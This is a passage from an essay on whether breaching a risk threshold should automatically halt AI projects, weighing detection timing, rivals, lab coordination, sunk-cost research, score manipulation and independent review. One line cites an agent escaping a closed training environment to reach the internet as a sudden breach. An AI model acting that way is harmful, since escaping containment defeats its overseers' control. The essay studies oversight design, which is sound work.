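Missing cases of this kind also distort studies of cancelled systems. Suppose governments drop 150 systems quietly because they perform badly and another 50 after public protest. If researchers find 10% of the first group and 80% of the second, their list contains 15 quiet cancellations and 40 that followed protest. Protest would seem to account for 73% of cancellations, when the true figure is 25%. The Data Justice Lab's researchers had to work from public records and still found doubts about effectiveness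 in about half of their cases, so the real proportion is probably higher.

Scores can also change a project without ending it. The team in the hospital example twice redesigned its model to get under the limit, and outsiders would see no sign in the finished product that it had ever been over. To measure this effect, researchers would need the early scores of projects that changed course or disappeared, the limits they faced, and the reasons managers gave at the time. Most organisations that score their systems keep these records, at least for a while, but have little reason to share those of failed projects.

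## Should a breach stop a project automatically?

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, executives chose what to stop and for how long. An organisation could take that choice away from its managers by adopting a rule that every breach halts the project, with no discussion first. The case for such a rule has five premises:

1. The score tracks the risk.
2. The limit is in the right place.
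3. Somebody notices a breach in time to prevent the harm.
4. Stopping the project lowers the total risk, including the risk from whatever people use instead.
5. The organisation obeys the rule.

If all five premises are true, an automatic halt prevents harm that a committee might have persuaded itself to allow. There are good reasons to doubt that scores are reliable and that organisations choose their limits well. Even if both were perfect, the case for an automatic halt would still depend on the other three premises.

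### Noticing a breach in time

Some breaches are sudden events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed training environment. An automatic halt suits these well because they require little interpretation, although it can only limit the damage, since it comes after the event.

Gradual breaches are easier to miss. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, weeks before announcing the delay, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. METR had thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July were already over an early warning threshold in the same area. If the two thresholds are close together, a rule triggered only by the company's own finding could have taken effect months late.

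The safety buffer described earlier can also allow for such delays. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months in a company's models and the company tests for it every six months, a model that only just passes one test could have 2.8 times as much of the ability by the next. To stay below the dangerous level between tests, the company would have to set its trigger at about 35% of that level, or 84% if it tested every month. Frequent testing is better where the company can manage it, because a large buffer halts more harmless models.

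### Does stopping lower the total risk?

Halting a system also stops its benefits. Suppose a triage model prevents mistakes in 0.3% of cases, the improvement in the study described earlier. In a hospital with 200 emergency patients a day, switching it off for four weeks would mean about 17 more mis-triaged patients. If the breach was a false alarm, those patients would have been harmed without any gain in safety.

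The benefits at stake are larger for frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to bring great progress in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, and gives these benefits as one reason pausing AI development would be undesirable. A short halt only delays most of these benefits, though people who die in the meantime will miss them. An irreversible disaster could prevent them permanently, so a halt of a few weeks is easier to justify for that kind of risk than for a modest one.

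An automatic halt is harder to justify when rivals continue, because users may switch to a more harmful model. Suppose a company's model seriously harms two in every million users each year, and a competitor's harms five in every million. The company has 10 million users, so its model harms 20 people a year. If it halts and half its users switch to the competitor, the competitor's model will harm 25 of them a year. Halting lowers the total only if fewer than 40% of users switch, because the company's harm rate is 40% of its competitor's.

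But a company that has just found a breach may well have a more dangerous model than its rivals. If its model harms ten in every million users and a rival's harms five, halting it cuts the harm among ten million users from 100 people to 50, even if they all switch to the rival. The objection about rivals is therefore weak against a limit that stops an unusually dangerous model, though it is strong against one so strict that it stops the safest model on the market.

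These figures leave out the race to build more capable models. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If the American lead is six months to a year, a six-week halt uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of it. The United States could halt once or twice and still lead, but probably not if it halted after every minor breach.

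Mowshowitz is less convinced that a careful company makes everyone safer by staying ahead. Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and let competition for staff and customers push other companies to copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. On this view, a company that ignores a breach because its rivals might continue gives those rivals a reason to continue.

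The main benefit of a halt is time to build safeguards, which may take a lot of work. Constantin reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the end of November, though it is unclear from this figure how many were serious. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers, which detect attempts at misuse. A halt tied to a specific repair like this is more likely to reduce risk than one in which staff simply wait. An organisation with an automatic rule should therefore decide in advance who will work on safeguards during a halt, because otherwise it may restart the project without fixing the fault.

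### Pausing together

If every developer paused at once, no company would lose ground. Whether they would all keep to the agreement depends on what a company gains by continuing alone. Here are invented values, from one company's point of view:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 2 | 1 |

With these values, the company does better by pausing if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause, so the companies mainly need to trust each other. But if continuing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, the company does better by continuing no matter what its rival does. Trust then doesn't help, so the agreement needs someone who can detect and punish cheating.

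Most of the industry's leaders have publicly talked as if trust might be enough. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, cites a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other labs. Altman admitted that competitors might refuse. The next day, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, whose chip sales a slowdown could hurt, had dissented two days earlier.

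Companies can easily make a public promise, but trusting each other to keep it gets harder as their number grows. If a company has four rivals and each is 90% likely to keep its promise, the chance that all four do is 66%.

Under Amodei's plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of development together, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November he also asked Congress for a law that, Constantin reports, would have companies assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.

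The inspectors are the most useful part of this plan for a pause, because they could find out whether a company had secretly carried on. Anthropic has begun working with some inspectors. But inspectors in American companies can't see what Chinese developers are doing, so a worldwide pause would need similar inspections in China. Constantin reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

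Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A pause can benefit whichever company is ahead, because it stops the others from catching up. This is a good reason to have an outside body choose the terms, but it doesn't justify rejecting a pause, which could benefit Anthropic and still make everyone safer.

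Most ordinary AI products don't raise this problem. Patients don't move to a more reckless hospital because theirs has switched off its triage model.

### Why managers continue failing projects

The people in charge may not want to stop a project even if stopping would lower the total risk. One reason is *sunk costs*, money or effort that nobody can recover. If a project has already cost €4 million, and finishing it would cost €1 million more and bring in €800,000, the organisation should drop it. The €4 million is gone either way, but people often go on because they have already spent so much.

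Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 measurements of the sunk-cost effect and found clear evidence that it is real. One of their examples is Concorde, whose backers kept funding it partly because they didn't want to waste what they had spent. In one study the paper describes, people became steadily more willing to fund a project as the share of its budget already spent rose. But the effect doesn't appear everywhere. In a treasure-hunting computer game, most players ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. Across the studies, familiarity with economic decisions didn't reliably protect people from the effect, so a training course for managers is unlikely to solve the problem.

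Experiments on whether to continue with a failing product more closely resemble the decision an AI company faces after a breach. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) gave senior executives this choice about a new product and tested five ways to make them less committed to it. Giving them better information or having them set their own stopping rule at the launch helped little. The two most effective methods were committing them to a predetermined rule and bringing in a new decision maker for the decision. The new decision maker worked slightly better, but neither method fully removed the bias toward continuing.

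*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of the executives in that study continued with the product, depending on the condition. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to stop.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 142 people, about two-thirds of them MBA students and the rest midlevel managers. They read about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved valve for trucks. Some decided for themselves whether to launch it, and learned that a success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management. The others gave anonymous opinions to a boss, who made the decision.

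The participants then learned that after two years the valve had sold badly because of a production problem that nobody could fix. An analyst's report made the right choice fairly clear, since selling the equipment would bring in more than the company could expect to make by continuing. The researchers left out 12 people who had rejected the launch or whose forecasts suggested they would have. Of the other 130, 68 (52%) kept the product.

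Participants who had formed a good opinion of the valve early on gave too little weight to the bad news, whether or not they had decided to launch it themselves. Those who had launched it were more likely to continue, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for each person's beliefs about its prospects, so people were not mainly defending their own decision. A new decision maker who has spent a year hearing how promising a project is may therefore do little better than the old one.

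These experiments were about money, and participants had an analyst to tell them what each choice was worth. An AI team with a borderline risk score has no such analyst, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. But people may be more careful when they could kill someone than when they could lose money. Companies also sometimes stop even when it puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

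Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He may well mean it, but the company set this rule for itself, and the people who would have to change their minds are the ones who started out most convinced. The experiments suggest that such a promise is weak protection.

### Moving a score from 12 to 11

An organisation can also get around its halting rule without breaking it. For example, a hypothetical company might rate each project from 1 to 5 on likelihood, severity, the number of people affected, and how hard its failures are to detect, and halt any project whose four ratings add up to 12 or more.

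After eight months of work, a team scores its customer service agent 3 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 12. Somebody points out that the team's dashboard makes failures easy to detect. The team changes the 2 to a 1, the total falls to 11, and work continues.

The new rating may be correct, perhaps because the team installed the dashboard last week and has tested it. Or perhaps everyone knew about the dashboard when they agreed on the 2, and it only seemed important once they had added up the total. This can happen without anyone lying. If the company doesn't keep the first score, its records will show an ordinary project with a score of 11 in both cases.

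A team that wants a lower rating can often find somebody who honestly supports one. In the study of 30 security controls described earlier, two assessors gave the same rating only 60% of the time. If a second assessor disagreed with each of the company's four ratings 40% of the time, independently, and half the disagreements were downwards, there would be a 59% chance of at least one lower rating. The team could then accept only the second assessor's lower ratings.

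Koessler and colleagues list this temptation as one argument against risk thresholds, since uncertain estimates let a company produce the answer it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and to have different people make different parts of each estimate. In the invented company, four people could each give one rating without seeing the other three, so none of them would know that giving a 2 instead of a 1 would stop the project.

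The company could also look for patterns in its projects' scores. If 30 projects score 11 and only four score 12, some teams may be adjusting their ratings. But the teams may instead have redesigned their systems to score just under the limit, as the hospital did, so an auditor should check whether each system changed when its score did.

### How many halts would be mistakes?

Even honest scores stop many acceptable projects. Imagine 100 projects, of which five are truly unacceptable. The score flags four of those five, and also flags 10% of the 95 acceptable projects, which is 9.5 on average:

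| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Acceptable | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

If 5 of every 100 projects are bad, a score that catches 80% of bad projects and clears 90% of good ones will flag an average of 4 bad projects and 9.5 good ones. If every flagged project halts, only about 30% of the halts are justified. The share is this low because good projects outnumber bad ones 19 to 1.

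Halting every flagged project causes about 2.4 needless halts for each justified one (9.5 divided by 4). It is therefore worthwhile only if the harm prevented by a justified halt would cost more than about 2.4 needless halts. If a needless halt costs €500,000, that harm would have to cost more than about €1.2 million. An unacceptable medical system could easily do that much harm, but an unacceptable spam filter might not.

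The result also depends heavily on how common unacceptable projects are. If one project in 100 is unacceptable, the same score produces about 12 needless halts for each justified one. If 20 in 100 are, it produces one needless halt for every two justified ones. A company that copies another's halting rule may therefore get very different results.

Manipulated ratings make this worse, and the harm is hard to see because the share of justified halts stays the same. If half of the acceptable and half of the unacceptable flagged projects get their scores under the limit, the company halts two unacceptable projects and 4.75 acceptable ones. The share of justified halts is still 30%, but three unacceptable projects go ahead instead of one.

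An independent review of the flagged projects could prevent many of the mistakes. Suppose the reviewer upholds 90% of the justified halts and lifts 80% of the needless ones. That leaves 3.6 justified halts and 1.9 needless ones, so about 65% of the remaining halts are justified. The review avoids 7.6 needless halts but lets an average of 0.4 unacceptable projects through. Leaving aside the time and money the review takes, it is better than halting every flagged project unless preventing one harm is worth more than 19 needless halts.

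### A binding rule, advice or a default halt

The best argument for a binding rule is that it stops people from changing their standards after they see the result. Koessler and colleagues write that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that setting the limit in advance can prevent this. The experiments on failing products partly support them, since a predetermined rule helped but a rule that executives set for themselves did little. A company that writes its own limit and can rewrite it is more like those executives, and several frontier developers have already weakened their commitments.

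Koessler and colleagues argue that, as long as risk estimates are unreliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI systems but not determine them. After a breach, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, which might be able to veto the project or might have to approve it before it continued. Or the company might have to run further in-depth tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. As risk estimates improve, companies could rely on the thresholds more.

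A board that only receives a notice can file it and do nothing, whereas a company that needs a regulator's permission has to stop until the regulator grants it. Koessler and colleagues expect strategic considerations to influence these decisions, such as whether a competitor is likely to release a similar model soon. That is realistic, but such considerations would also be the most convenient excuse for managers to overrule a score.

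A default halt is a compromise between an advisory threshold and a binding rule. Work stops as soon as there is a breach, and it resumes only when an independent person lifts the halt and records the reasons. If everyone is too busy or afraid of an argument to act, the project stays halted, whereas under an advisory threshold it would continue. Unlike a binding rule, a default halt lets the independent person correct a false alarm.

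For most AI projects this is the best of the three, because scores are unreliable enough that someone should question them, and managers are too committed to their projects to do it. A binding rule makes more sense for the few hazards that could kill thousands of people, where preventing the harm easily outweighs 19 needless halts.

The experiments suggest that the reviewer should be new to the project and not already have a high opinion of it, so the reviewer should study the test results before hearing the team's case for continuing. The team's managers should have no say over the reviewer's pay or career.

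The share of halts a reviewer lifts is a poor measure of the reviewer's judgment. In the example of 100 projects, the reviewer lifts eight of the 13.5 halts, or 59%, and is right about nearly all of them. A reviewer who never lifts a halt probably isn't looking very hard. The company would learn more by following the projects that resumed. If the reviewer is as good as the one in the example, about 5% of those projects should prove unacceptable. If 25% do, the recorded reasons for lifting the halts may show which arguments the reviewer should have stopped believing.
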